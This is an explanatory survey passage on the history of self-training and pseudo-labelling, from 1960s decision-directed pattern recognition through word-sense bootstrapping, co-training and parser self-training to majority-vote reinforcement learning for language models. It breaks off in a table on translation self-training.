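# Precursors of label-free reasoning rewards: from pseudo-labels to majority-vote reinforcement learning

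## Self-training, voting and rewards: the basic terms

Self-training trains a machine learning model on labels that the model, or an earlier version of it, assigned to unlabelled data. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as the letter shown in a scanned image or the solution to a sum. A pseudo-label is a prediction used in place of a missing label. Labels usually come from people and cost money, while unlabelled examples are plentiful, so researchers have looked for ways to do without labels since the 1960s.

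Researchers later applied the idea to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Since 2025 they have also used it in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs. In a common version, the model answers the same question many times, the most frequent answer replaces the answer key, and training favours responses that match it. Test-time reinforcement learning (2025) is an early example.

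### The loop

Self-training runs as a loop of four steps:

1. Label: the current model predicts an answer for each unlabelled example.
2. Filter: some rule keeps the predictions that look reliable and sets the rest aside.
3. Update: the model trains on the kept predictions as if they were true labels, often alongside some real ones.
4. Repeat: the updated model labels the data again.

*Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard version for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A first classifier learns from a small labelled set. It then scores the unlabelled examples, and those whose score passes a threshold receive a pseudo-label and move into the training set. A new classifier learns from the enlarged set, and the process repeats until no unlabelled examples remain or none of those left passes the threshold. A weight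 in the training objective controls how much the pseudo-labels count relative to the real labels.

The loop depends on the filter. Amini and colleagues point out that if the first round accepted every prediction, the next classifier would perform just like the first, because it would only learn to reproduce the first one's predictions. The threshold is harder to choose. A low threshold lets in many wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on scores that the classifier learned from a small sample and that can be biased. The best value may also change from one round to the next.

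Methods from the 1960s to 2025 follow this outline but differ in the details. The label may come from one prediction or from a vote among many. The filter may be a score threshold or a check against a known answer, and some methods have no filter. The update may train a new model from scratch or slightly adjust the old one, and the number of rounds ranges from one to thousands.

### Confidence and entropy

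Many filters measure how sure the model is. Classifiers and language models both assign a probability to every option, and the model's confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the options and expressed in bits. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when every option is equally likely.

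In a worked example from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a language model continues "The dog chased" from a toy vocabulary of cat, ball and car. The model computes raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for the three words. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The confidence is the highest probability, 0.659. The entropy is 1.22 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if the three words were equally likely.

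High confidence does not guarantee a right answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 out of 100 predictions made at 0.8 are correct. The paper compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on the same image classification task. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. If a network is overconfident in this way, a filter that keeps every prediction above 0.9 will admit more errors than it would with a calibrated network. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that training a language model on its own confidence or agreement works when its initial confidence correlates with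 correctness, and fails badly when it does not.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks an end marker or reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so each run can turn out differently. Voting depends on sampling because it compares several answers to the same prompt, and greedy decoding would make them all identical.

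Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every raw score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. In the three-word example this gives:

| Temperature | cat | ball | car | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 1.48 |

(The paper gives about 0.90 for "cat" at temperature 0.5, but its own formula gives 0.86.) *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes an equivalent method that starts from the probabilities, raising each one to the power 1/temperature and then rescaling them to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. As the temperature falls towards 0, the draw approaches greedy decoding, and as it rises, the probabilities become more equal. Temperature changes only the draw, not the model. Training can have a similar effect on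 the model itself, called sharpening, by moving probability towards outputs that were already more likely.

Language models tend to do better on problems that take several steps when they write out their reasoning before the final answer. This reasoning is called a rationale, or chain of thought. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a multiple-choice test of common sense, with a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. According to the rationale, the answer should be a place where groceries go before the checkout, and a grocery cart fits best among the choices, so the answer is the cart. Different rationales can lead to the same answer, and a faulty one can reach the right answer by luck.

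Suppose a model answers one arithmetic question 16 times. Seven of its rationales end in 12, five end in 15, and the other four end in four different numbers. The majority answer is 12, though its vote share is only 7/16, or 44%. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, returns this majority answer instead of the answer from a single sample.

Vote share and entropy measure different things. A model might word its solution in many ways, with high entropy at many tokens, and still answer 12 every time. He et al. make a similar distinction between certainty-based rewards, which use the model's token probabilities, and ensemble-based rewards, which use agreement between separate samples. They trace the certainty-based group to two older techniques for classifiers, entropy minimisation and high-confidence pseudo-labels.

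### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For language models, the score often came from a reward model, a second network that learned to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a simple checking function and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". For a mathematics question, the function compares the final answer with the gold answer (the reference answer known to be correct) and does not check the rationale. A common version gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

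A widely used form of the method scores several responses to the same question and compares them with each other. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it to train the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They trained it for 10,400 steps, and at each step they sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at temperature 1. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping to the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

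The number that drives each update is the group-relative advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one response, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. If the gold answer for the earlier 16 responses is 15, five responses score 1 and eleven score 0, so the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1.48 and each wrong one gets −0.67. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Two further terms in the objective keep the model from changing too much at once.

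*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in a response shares the same advantage. A wrong step in a rationale therefore gets as much credit as the right steps around it if the final answer matches.

If all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. The largest advantages come from questions where almost all the responses are right or almost all are wrong. For example, when only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this effect among the biases of dividing by the standard deviation, and some versions of the method omit the division.

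This method becomes label-free when the majority answer replaces the gold answer as the target. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) defines the gold reward and the majority-vote reward by the same rule, so the two are identical when the majority answer is right. In the example it is wrong, so the seven responses that end in 12 now get +1.13 and the five correct ones get −0.88. Taken by itself, the update for that question pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The effect of a whole batch is less obvious, because all the questions in it change the same parameters.

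### Three amounts of supervision

Methods that train a model on its own outputs differ in what people have to supply. Classic self-training starts with a few labelled examples and a much larger unlabelled set. It trains the first classifier on the labelled examples, which usually stay in the training data in later rounds as some check on the pseudo-labels.

Other methods need questions with gold answers but no rationales. In one experiment, Zelikman and colleagues had 9,741 common-sense questions with answers but only ten examples with written rationales, which they placed in the prompt. The model wrote rationales for all the questions, and the researchers used the gold answers to choose which ones to keep for training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also trained with gold answers and no human-written rationales.

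"Label-free" refers to methods that need only questions. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes label-free reinforcement learning as deriving its supervision from model outputs. One of its examples is R-Zero, a system in which a model also generates the questions.

The term "label-free" describes the reward, and human judgement can still enter by other routes. Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes this case for computer vision. A photographer chooses to put an object in the centre of the frame, and someone else chooses to include the photograph in a dataset, so a model trained on the images picks up both choices without any labels. Lao asks authors to state which parts of their method are label-free and which depend on human supervision. This request makes equal sense for language models. Somebody usually picked the questions, probably because they have one short answer that a program can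 compare, and the prompt may contain worked examples. The starting model may also have been trained on example responses. According to Barolo, people wrote roughly 13,000 of these for InstructGPT, an early case.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is a more serious problem because its text can include the test questions and their answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model used in many label-free experiments, reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2% correctly, so skill at guessing the rest of a problem can't explain its MATH-500 results.

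A higher MATH-500 score after label-free training may therefore be partly recall. Wu and colleagues also trained the Qwen model with random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy still rose noticeably. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards reliably improved accuracy but random rewards did not.

Researchers may also use gold answers to choose which version of the model to report. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) uses rewards that need no labels. But for methods that improved on the starting model, the researchers stopped training where accuracy was highest on a validation set, a separate group of questions with known answers. Someone who had only questions would need another way to decide when to stop.

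## Machines trained on their own decisions, 1965–1966

*Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965), an early analysis of self-training for signal detection, compared a machine that learned from a teacher with one that learned from its own output. A year later, George Nagy and Glenn Shelton used similar self-training to read printed characters.

### Taught and untaught detectors

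In Scudder's problem, a fixed pattern appears at random times in a noisy signal, as a radar echo might. The machine must decide whether each stretch of signal contains the pattern, and it must learn the pattern's shape along the way.

If the shape were known, the best detector would be a matched filter, which multiplies the incoming signal by a copy of the pattern, point by point, and adds up the products. It reports the pattern whenever the total passes a threshold. Suppose the pattern is 2, −1, 2. A noisy stretch that contains it might read 1.5, −0.5, 2.5, giving 3 + 0.5 + 5 = 8.5. A stretch of pure noise such as 0.5, 0.5, −1 gives −1.5.

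A "taught" machine has a teacher that tells it whether each stretch contained the pattern. The noise varies between occurrences while the pattern stays the same, so the machine's estimate of the pattern's shape improves with more examples. Scudder proved that this machine converges to the matched filter with probability one, and he derived approximate error rates for the stages before convergence.

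The "untaught" machine is the same device without the teacher. When it decides that the pattern is present, it learns from that stretch as if a teacher had confirmed the decision. Scudder showed that this machine does not converge to the matched filter. He also derived its long-run error rate and concluded that in any practical case it performs almost as well as the taught machine. He simulated both machines and compared their errors over time with his theory's predictions.

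Engineers came to call this kind of learning "decision-directed". Amini and colleagues treat the term as another name for self-training and cite Scudder's paper for one of the earliest versions.

### Wrong averages, right boundary

A machine can learn the wrong thing and still perform well. A made-up example, simpler than Scudder's problem, shows how.

Suppose a machine takes one measurement of each input and sorts the inputs into two equally common classes, A and B. The measurements for each class follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for A and −1 for B. The machine stores an estimate of each mean and puts its boundary halfway between them. If both estimates are correct, the boundary is at 0, the best possible place, and the machine misclassifies 16% of inputs because the two curves overlap.

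Now the machine loses its teacher. It labels everything above 0 as A and everything below 0 as B, then recalculates the means from these labels. The group labelled A differs from the real class A in two ways:

- It lacks the members of A that fell below 0. The members that remain have a mean of 1.29.
- It includes the members of B that fell above 0. They make up 16% of the group and have a mean of 0.53.

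The mean of the whole group is 0.84 × 1.29 + 0.16 × 0.53, or about 1.17. By symmetry, the estimate for B is about −1.17. Both estimates are wrong, and more data will not correct them, because the error comes from the labels. But the halfway point between them is still 0, so the machine classifies exactly as well as it would with the true means, and another round of training changes nothing.

The bias doesn't change the machine's accuracy, but it would inflate any confidence the machine reported. The classes look further apart than they are, and each looks narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.80 instead of 1. For a measurement of 0.5, the true probability of class A is 73%, but a machine using its own estimates would calculate 86%.

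The boundary stays in place because the mistakes on the two sides balance, which they no longer do if one class is more common. Suppose 80% of inputs belong to A. A teacher's labels would still give means of +1 and −1 and a boundary at 0. Without the teacher, the machine labels inputs below 0 as B, but 43% of them belong to A. These inputs raise the mean of the group labelled B, which moves the boundary to 0.15. More members of A then fall on the wrong side, and the boundary moves further. It settles at about 0.39, and the error rate rises from 16% to 23%. Self-training has moved the boundary away from the best position for these proportions, which is −0.69.

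A bad start also causes errors, which further training may or may not correct. If the classes are equally common and the boundary starts at 1, one round of self-training moves it only to 0.57, and the next to 0.33. The boundary approaches 0 after enough rounds, but a machine that stopped early would keep much of the original error. If the machine starts with its two estimates swapped, so that it calls the upper group B, the boundary still settles at 0, but the machine gets 84% of its inputs wrong. It never corrects the swap, because nothing in the unlabelled measurements indicates which group should have which name.

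Nagy and Veeramachaneni (2008), in *Adaptive and Interactive Approaches to Document Analysis*, make the same point about mixtures of normal distributions in general. With enough unlabelled examples, a program can estimate the shape of each component to any precision, but it still needs at least one labelled example to match components to classes better than chance.

### A self-correcting character reader

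*Self-Corrective Character Recognition System* (Nagy and Shelton, 1966) tested self-training on printed text. Reading machines of the time had to handle many typefaces, and the same letter can look quite different from one to another, but a single page often uses only one. Nagy and Shelton wanted a machine that started with a rough description of each character and adjusted itself to the font on the page.

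Nagy (2012), in *Estimation, Learning, and Adaptation*, recalled how the experiment went:

1. An ordinary, ready-made classifier labelled a set of scanned printed characters.
2. A new classifier took those labels as correct and trained on them.
3. The new classifier labelled the characters again, and another classifier trained on its labels.
4. The researchers repeated the cycle for several rounds.

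The second classifier made fewer errors than the first on these characters, which are the ones the machine needs to read correctly. The error rate kept dropping for several rounds and then levelled off.

Nagy and Veeramachaneni describe one of the simplest classifiers that can learn this way. It stores the average features of each kind of character, labels each character according to the nearest average, then recomputes the averages using those labels.

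Suppose one feature responds to serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters. If the initial reference for "n" comes from fonts with serifs, it will include this feature. In a font without serifs, many examples of "n" will still match that reference better than any other because their other features fit. Once the machine averages these examples, the serif feature drops out of the reference. The machine may then correctly label a faint or smudged "n" that it first mislabeled as another letter.

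A classifier with just one reference per character can change even if it accepts every label it assigns. It cannot store all of its earlier decisions, so some characters get new labels when the references move. In the two-class example, the boundary moved from 1 to 0.57 although the machine had accepted every label. Amini and colleagues warn that a classifier that accepts every label may learn nothing new, but their warning fits flexible classifiers that can learn almost any set of labels exactly, such as the neural networks in which researchers later used confidence thresholds.

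Nagy and Veeramachaneni note that the final references in such a classifier depend only on the initial references and the characters it reads. Either can cause errors. If the initial reference for "c" resembles the new font's "e" more than its "c", the classifier will assign examples of "e" to it, and the updated reference will resemble "e" even more. If a page contains only three examples of "q", one wrong label among them can badly distort the average. The characters also need to come from a single source, because an average over several fonts may fit none of them well.

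Good labels improve the references, which then produce more good labels, but bad labels can compound in the same way. Close matches don't show which is happening, because a reference that has drifted from "c" to "e" will closely match many e's and label them all "c".

### "We were lucky"

Ho and Agrawala (1967), in *On the self-learning scheme of Nagy and Shelton*, built a mathematical model to explain why the scheme worked. More than four decades later, Nagy wrote that the falling error rate had surprised and delighted him and his colleagues. He summarised Ho and Agrawala's point as "we were lucky", because all the datasets in the experiments happened to meet restrictive conditions.

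Later experiments suggest that this luck was fairly common in character recognition. In *Self-correcting 100-font classifier*, Baird and Nagy (1994) started with a classifier that could read any of 100 typefaces moderately well and let it retrain itself on one typeface at a time. They tested it on 6.4 million artificially distorted images of 80 different characters. Self-training improved accuracy on 95 of the typefaces but not on the other five, and on average it reduced the error rate by a factor of 2.5. Nagy wrote that Baird judged the expected gain to be considerable and the risk small, which is reasonable given these results.

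Nagy and Harsha Veeramachaneni later tried a version that re-estimated the spread of each class as well as its mean. On hand-printed digits, it did even better than adjusting the means alone. They also list uses of decision-directed methods outside character recognition, in transcribing Morse code and in mapping land from satellite or aerial images.

Despite these successes, Nagy wrote in 2012 that researchers still had no necessary and sufficient conditions to guarantee that the method would reduce errors on a set of characters from one source. The method also needs good initial references. Similarly, in 2026 experiments with language models, the outcome depended on the starting model.

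Nagy and Veeramachaneni use the word "style" for the statistical resemblance between shapes that come from the same writer, printer or typeface. One clear "e" on a page is evidence about what a blurred "e" on the same page should look like. A classifier that keeps averaging its own labels exploits this resemblance within each class, but it does not use the fact that the shape of one letter can help predict the shape of another. If the "n" in a font has no serifs, for instance, the "h" and the "m" will not have them either.

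Nagy and Veeramachaneni also warned that a classifier that adjusts itself as it reads may wander "off course", perhaps after mislabelling a whole batch of characters, and never recover. They recommended testing it from time to time on a typical set of characters with known labels and, if the error rate is too high, restoring the settings learned from the original, trusted training set. Commercial systems also limited the danger by seldom adapting over more than a page, or about 2,000 characters.

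People must label some characters for both the test set and the original training set. Nagy even wrote that there is "no such thing as unsupervised learning". He compared the self-trained classifier to an apprentice who learns from a journeyman and ends up better at the job. The 1965 classifier had no correct labels to train on, but its first labels came from a classifier that could already recognize characters.

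## Self-training in language processing, 1995–2019

Researchers in language processing later tried to start self-training with much less than a working classifier, sometimes with a single clue word for each class. Between 1995 and 2019 they applied it to word meanings, web pages, grammar and translation, with very uneven results. Most of the gains came when the pseudo-labels contained information that the model being trained lacked, or when random noise during training stopped the model from merely copying them.

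### Two seed words for "plant"

"Plant" can mean a living thing or a factory. Choosing the right meaning from the context is called word sense disambiguation, and programs usually learned it from examples that people had labelled by hand. Yarowsky, in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995), replaced those examples with a few clue words. He demonstrated the method on 7,538 occurrences of "plant", each stored with the words around it:

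1. Seed: label every occurrence that has "life" in its context as living, and every one that has "manufacturing" as factory. This labelled 82 and 106 occurrences and left the other 98% unlabelled.
2. Train: find other clues that separate the two labelled groups, and rank them in a decision list.
3. Label: apply the list to all the occurrences, and add those whose probability passes a threshold to the labelled groups.
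4. Repeat the training and labelling until the groups stop changing.

The decision list divides the probability of one meaning given a clue by the probability of the other, and ranks clues by the logarithm of this ratio. If "plant" means a living thing 99 times out of 100 when a certain word is nearby, the ratio is 99 and its natural logarithm is 4.6. Many clues have appeared with only one meaning, which would make the ratio infinite, so the program smooths the counts first. To label an occurrence, it uses only the highest-ranked clue present. In "the loss of animal and plant species through extinction", that clue is "species", so the program labels "plant" as a living thing.

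The first list contained the seed words and some new clues, such as "animal" for living things and "equipment" for factories. "Animal" was included because some seed examples contained phrases like "plant and animal life". This clue could then label an occurrence in "plant and animal tissue", which contains neither seed word, making "tissue" a possible clue for the next round. By the end, clues that covered more of the text, such as "plant growth", "car" and "union", had replaced the seed words at the top of the list.

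Yarowsky's explanation is that language is redundant. The text around a word often contains several clues to its meaning, so the program can use a label based on one clue to learn the others.

### Help from the rest of the document

Yarowsky also used the rule that a word nearly always has the same meaning throughout a document, which he called "one sense per discourse". He checked this on 37,232 hand-labelled examples of ten words. When a word occurred more than once in a document, it had its most common meaning in that document 99.8% of the time. The rule could not help with about half of the examples, because the word occurred only once in the document.

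The rule can correct the decision list because it uses the labels of other occurrences in the document, whereas the list uses only nearby words. In one document, the list labelled three occurrences of "plant" as living and a fourth, in "protected by plant parts remaining from", as a factory. The rule changed the fourth label to living. It can also label occurrences that the list had left undecided, and their contexts then provide new clues.

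The rule has exceptions. An occurrence can keep a confident label that differs from the majority, and if a word occurs only twice with two different labels, there is no majority to follow. When Yarowsky applied the rule after every round, he returned all of a word's occurrences in a document to the unlabelled pool if their labels were seriously divided.

He tested the method on 12 words, using text from a collection of 460 million words:

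| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the more common meaning | 63.9% |
| One seed word per meaning | 90.6% |
| Seeds from dictionary definitions | 94.8% |
| Seeds from a quick human check of frequent neighbouring words | 95.5% |
| Dictionary seeds, with the document rule after every round | 96.5% |
| Decision list trained on hand-labelled examples | 96.1% |

The fairest comparison is between self-training without the document rule (95.5%) and the supervised, hand-trained list (96.1%), which did not use the rule either. With the rule, self-training slightly outperformed the supervised list.

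Yarowsky's algorithm could undo early mistakes. In each round, an occurrence kept its label only if the label's probability was still above the threshold. If new examples weakened the evidence for a label enough, the occurrence returned to the unlabelled pool and could later receive the other label. Yarowsky found that this typically corrected errors from misleading seed words, but he warned that some strong clues could remain tied to the wrong sense. To fix these, he widened the context window after the process had settled and randomly varied the threshold.

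These measures did not always make up for poor seed words. For "sake", which can mean benefit or a Japanese drink, starting from one seed word per meaning gave 59.6% accuracy, below the 82.8% from always choosing the more common meaning. Seed words from a dictionary gave 95.8%.

In 1999, Collins and Singer published a "cautious" version that also slowed the growth of the labelled set. As Whitney and Sarkar describe it in *Bootstrapping via Graph Propagation* (2012), the first round keeps at most five clues for each class, choosing the most frequent of those that pass the threshold. The limit then rises by five each round. This restricts the number of new labels and favours those likely to be right.

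### Co-training

Yarowsky's document rule gave his classifier a second source of evidence. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) turned this idea into a general method. Co-training needs two descriptions, or "views", of every example, each sufficient to classify it given enough labelled data. A separate classifier learns from each view, and each classifier supplies pseudo-labels for the other.

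Blum and Mitchell trained two classifiers to pick out course home pages among 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments. One classifier used the text on the page, and the other used the text of links pointing to it. They started with three labelled course pages and nine other labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier chose the one page it most confidently considered a course page and the three it most confidently considered something else, and these pages were added to a shared training set.

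The page classifier's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain few words. The combined classifier's error rate fell from 11.1% to 5.0%, or from about 29 mistakes to 13 on a test set of 263 pages. These figures are averages over five random splits of a single dataset.

Blum and Mitchell's theory assumes that the two views are conditionally independent given the label. Among course pages, for instance, the words in a link must say nothing further about the words on the page, and the same must be true among the other pages. If so, even a poor classifier for one view can train a good one for the other. An invented example shows why:

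- 22% of pages are course pages. The word "homework" appears on 60% of them and on 5% of other pages.
- The link classifier knows only one clue, the phrase "lecture notes". It appears in links to 10% of all pages, and only half of these are course pages.
- If the link classifier labels those pages as course pages, half of its positive labels are wrong. But "homework" still appears on 32.5% of the pages with a positive label and on only 15% of the rest, so the page classifier correctly learns that "homework" indicates a course.

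The wrong labels do little harm here because they fall on a random selection of non-course pages. If most of them fell on research seminar pages, the page classifier would learn to treat seminar vocabulary as a sign of a course page and pass the mistake back. Blum and Mitchell proved that, under the independence assumption, unlabelled examples can raise a weak initial classifier to any desired accuracy, provided that the second view is learnable from randomly mislabelled examples. They added that such a strong conclusion makes the assumption look less plausible.

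They also reinterpreted Yarowsky's method as co-training, with the nearby words as one view and the identity of the document as the other.

### Choosing seeds without a person

Seed words were the last input a person had to supply, and Eisner and Karakos (2005) automated their selection in *Bootstrapping Without the Boot*. They generated 200 pairs of seed words for each of six ambiguous English words from Canadian parliamentary debates, trained a classifier from each pair, and then tried to predict which classifier was best.

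The prediction combined several signs of success:

- agreement with the other 199 classifiers
- agreement with copies trained from the same seeds on random samples of the data
- confidence on the training examples, corrected for any general preference for one meaning

Eisner and Karakos still needed some known answers to decide how much each sign should count. In one version, these came from hand-labelled examples of two other words, "plant" and "tank". In another, they came from artificial words, made for example by replacing every "banana" and every "wine" in a text with "banana-wine". The original text then shows which meaning is correct each time. The researchers scored the final classifiers using the French translations of the debates, which have different words for the two meanings.

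For each of the six words, both versions beat two pairs of seeds that the researchers had picked by hand. The version tuned on "plant" and "tank" found the best of the 200 pairs for four of the words.

Agreement alone was a poor guide to accuracy. For "duty", the classifier that agreed most with the others was right 64.7% of the time, compared with 70.1% for always choosing the more common meaning and 86.2% for the best seeds. The classifier with the highest agreement also fell below the common-meaning baseline for "land" and "language". Many classifiers can agree on a distinction unrelated to meaning, so their agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

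### Parsers trained on their own trees

A parser finds the grammatical structure of a sentence and represents it as a tree. In "Corporate profits rose", the tree groups "corporate profits" into a noun phrase, the subject of "rose". Parsers of this period learned from the Penn Treebank, which includes about 40,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences with trees annotated by hand.

Parsers are usually scored by f-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Precision (P) is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the correct phrases that the parser finds. If a parser produces 20 phrases, 18 of them correct, and the true trees contain 24, its precision is 90%, its recall is 75% and its f-score is 82%.

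Charniak (1997), in *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics*, ran a trained parser on about 30 million words of unlabelled newspaper text and treated its most probable trees as correct. After retraining, the average of precision and recall rose from 86.95% to 87.45%, though about 0.1 points of the gain came from a separate change. Later papers described the experiment as a failure, including *When is Self-Training Effective for Parsing?* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2008), which said that self-training had not improved the parser.

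In *Bootstrapping Statistical Parsers from Small Datasets* (2003), Steedman, Osborne and colleagues compared self-training with co-training. They trained two parsers, which used different kinds of grammar, on 500 treebank sentences each. In every round, each parser analysed 30 new sentences, and the 20 most probable trees became training data. The main parser's f-score fell from 74.4% to 74.3% when it trained on its own trees, but rose to 76.9% when it trained on the other parser's. The second parser also got worse when it trained on its own output.

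This comparison is the clearest evidence that useful labels need to contain something new, because the main parser started from the same point in both experiments and received the same number of trees. With co-training, performance levelled off after about 80 rounds and then began to fall, probably because of errors in the added trees. Co-training also helped less when the parser started with 1,000 treebank sentences, raising its score only from 78.6% to 79.0%. Labelling another 500 sentences by hand therefore helped more than co-training did.

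McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) achieved a larger improvement in *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*. In their system, a parser proposed its 50 most probable trees for a sentence, and a separately trained model called a reranker chose among them. The reranker learned from the same treebank as the parser but could use about 1.3 million features of a complete tree, such as the words on either side of a phrase boundary. The parser could not easily use such information because it built its trees from more local decisions.

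The researchers labelled sentences from the *Los Angeles Times* in two ways, taking either the parser's first choice or the reranker's. They then retrained the parser on the treebank and the new trees together, and tested it without the reranker:

| Sentences added | F-score with the parser's choices | F-score with the reranker's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 50,000 | 90.1% | 90.7% |
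| 500,000 | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.0% | 90.8% |

Training the parser on its own choices made it slightly worse, while training it on the reranker's choices made it better. The final system's training data included 1.75 million added sentences, with each treebank sentence given five times the weight of a new one. The complete system, including the reranker, reached an f-score of 92.1% on the standard test, 1.1 points above the previous best result. Self-training accounted for 0.8 points of the gain and better reranker features for 0.3.

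Retraining also raised the probability of the parser's top tree relative to that of its fiftieth, by a factor of about four on average. This resembles sharpening, but here the added confidence was justified because the top trees were also more accurate.

### Four explanations for the parsing result

In 2006 the researchers could not say why the reranker made such a difference. Two years later, McClosky and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the success of self-training:

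- **A quality threshold.** Perhaps a parser must reach a certain accuracy before its labels are good enough. The researchers trained a parser on only 10% of the treebank, which gave an f-score of 85.8%. Self-training without the reranker raised it to 87.7%. A parser trained on the full treebank was more accurate but gained nothing this way, so they rejected this explanation.
- **Search errors.** A parser takes shortcuts and can miss trees that it would have rated highly. The researchers gave the original parser the extra trees that the self-trained one had found. Its f-score, with the reranker choosing, rose from 91.5% to 91.7%, while the self-trained system scored 92.0%. Better searching therefore explained only part of the gain.
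- **Different features in the reranker.** A reranker limited to features that the parser already roughly captured gave a final score of 90.4%. One that used only the other features gave 91.1%, close to the 91.3% for the full set. This supports the idea that the reranker supplied missing information. But each reranker both labelled the new sentences and chose the final trees, so the scores mix two effects.
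- **New words and new combinations.** The number of previously unseen words in a sentence did not predict improvement. The number of unseen word pairs did, especially pairs in which one word is grammatically attached to the other. When the researchers transferred only the self-trained parser's statistics on such pairs to the original parser, they recovered about 30% of the gain.

None of the four explained everything. The results for word pairs suggest that the parser mainly learned new combinations of familiar words. The reranker helped by choosing better trees for those combinations.

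The threshold experiment is harder to reconcile with this account. A parser trained on 10% of the treebank improved by 1.9 points without a reranker, a second parser or deliberate noise, probably because about 4,000 sentences leave many common words unseen. A parser can often infer a new word's role from its neighbours, and retraining stores that role for use in sentences where the context is less informative. McClosky and colleagues cite Reichart and Rappoport's earlier finding that unseen words strongly predicted gains when the labelled set was small.

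The missing information can therefore come from the unlabelled text itself. This also applies to Yarowsky's program, which learned most of its clues before the document rule made any difference, and it may explain Charniak's half point. Steedman and colleagues, however, saw no gain with only 500 labelled sentences, perhaps because their parser added just 20 trees per round, about 2,000 in 100 rounds, while the 2008 experiment added a million at once. Their filter also favoured trees with high probability. Longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities, so the filter probably selected short, easy ones from which the parser could learn little.

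Çelebi and Özgür, in *Self-training a Constituency Parser using N-gram Trees* (2014), reasoned that a faulty tree still contains correct pieces. They cut their parser's trees into fragments covering three to six words and trained on those, without a reranker. The best result was an f-score of 89.3%, up from 88.7%, but adding another 2,000 fragments in the same setup reduced it to 88.0%. The best score came from one of 96 combinations tested on only 603 short sentences, so some of the gain may be due to chance. When they chose fragments by confidence, the score hardly changed however many they added, as one would expect if those fragments contained nothing new for the parser.

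### Translation, summarisation and noise

By 2019, neural networks had become the main approach to machine translation. Their outputs are whole sentences, and a model trained on little data may get much of each one wrong. In *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, He, Gu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could still learn from such outputs.

Researchers trained a model on 100,000 pairs of English and German sentences, then used it to translate 3.8 million more English sentences into German. They trained a second model on these translations alone, and then on the original pairs. The first model scored 15.6 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. One round of self-training raised the score to 17.9 when the second model started from scratch, and to 17.5 when it started from the first model's parameters.

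The gain from continued training was puzzling. Suppose a model samples translations from its own probabilities and then trains to make them more likely. Each translation y pushes the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(y), and it appears with probability p(y). The average push is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. On average, the model should stay where it is.

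The experiment differed from this calculation in two ways. The model had produced its translations by beam search, a method that looks for highly probable sentences instead of sampling. Training had also used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step. He and colleagues removed each in turn:

| How the model produced its translations | BLEU with dropout | BLEU without dropout |
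|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 17.5 | 16.3 |
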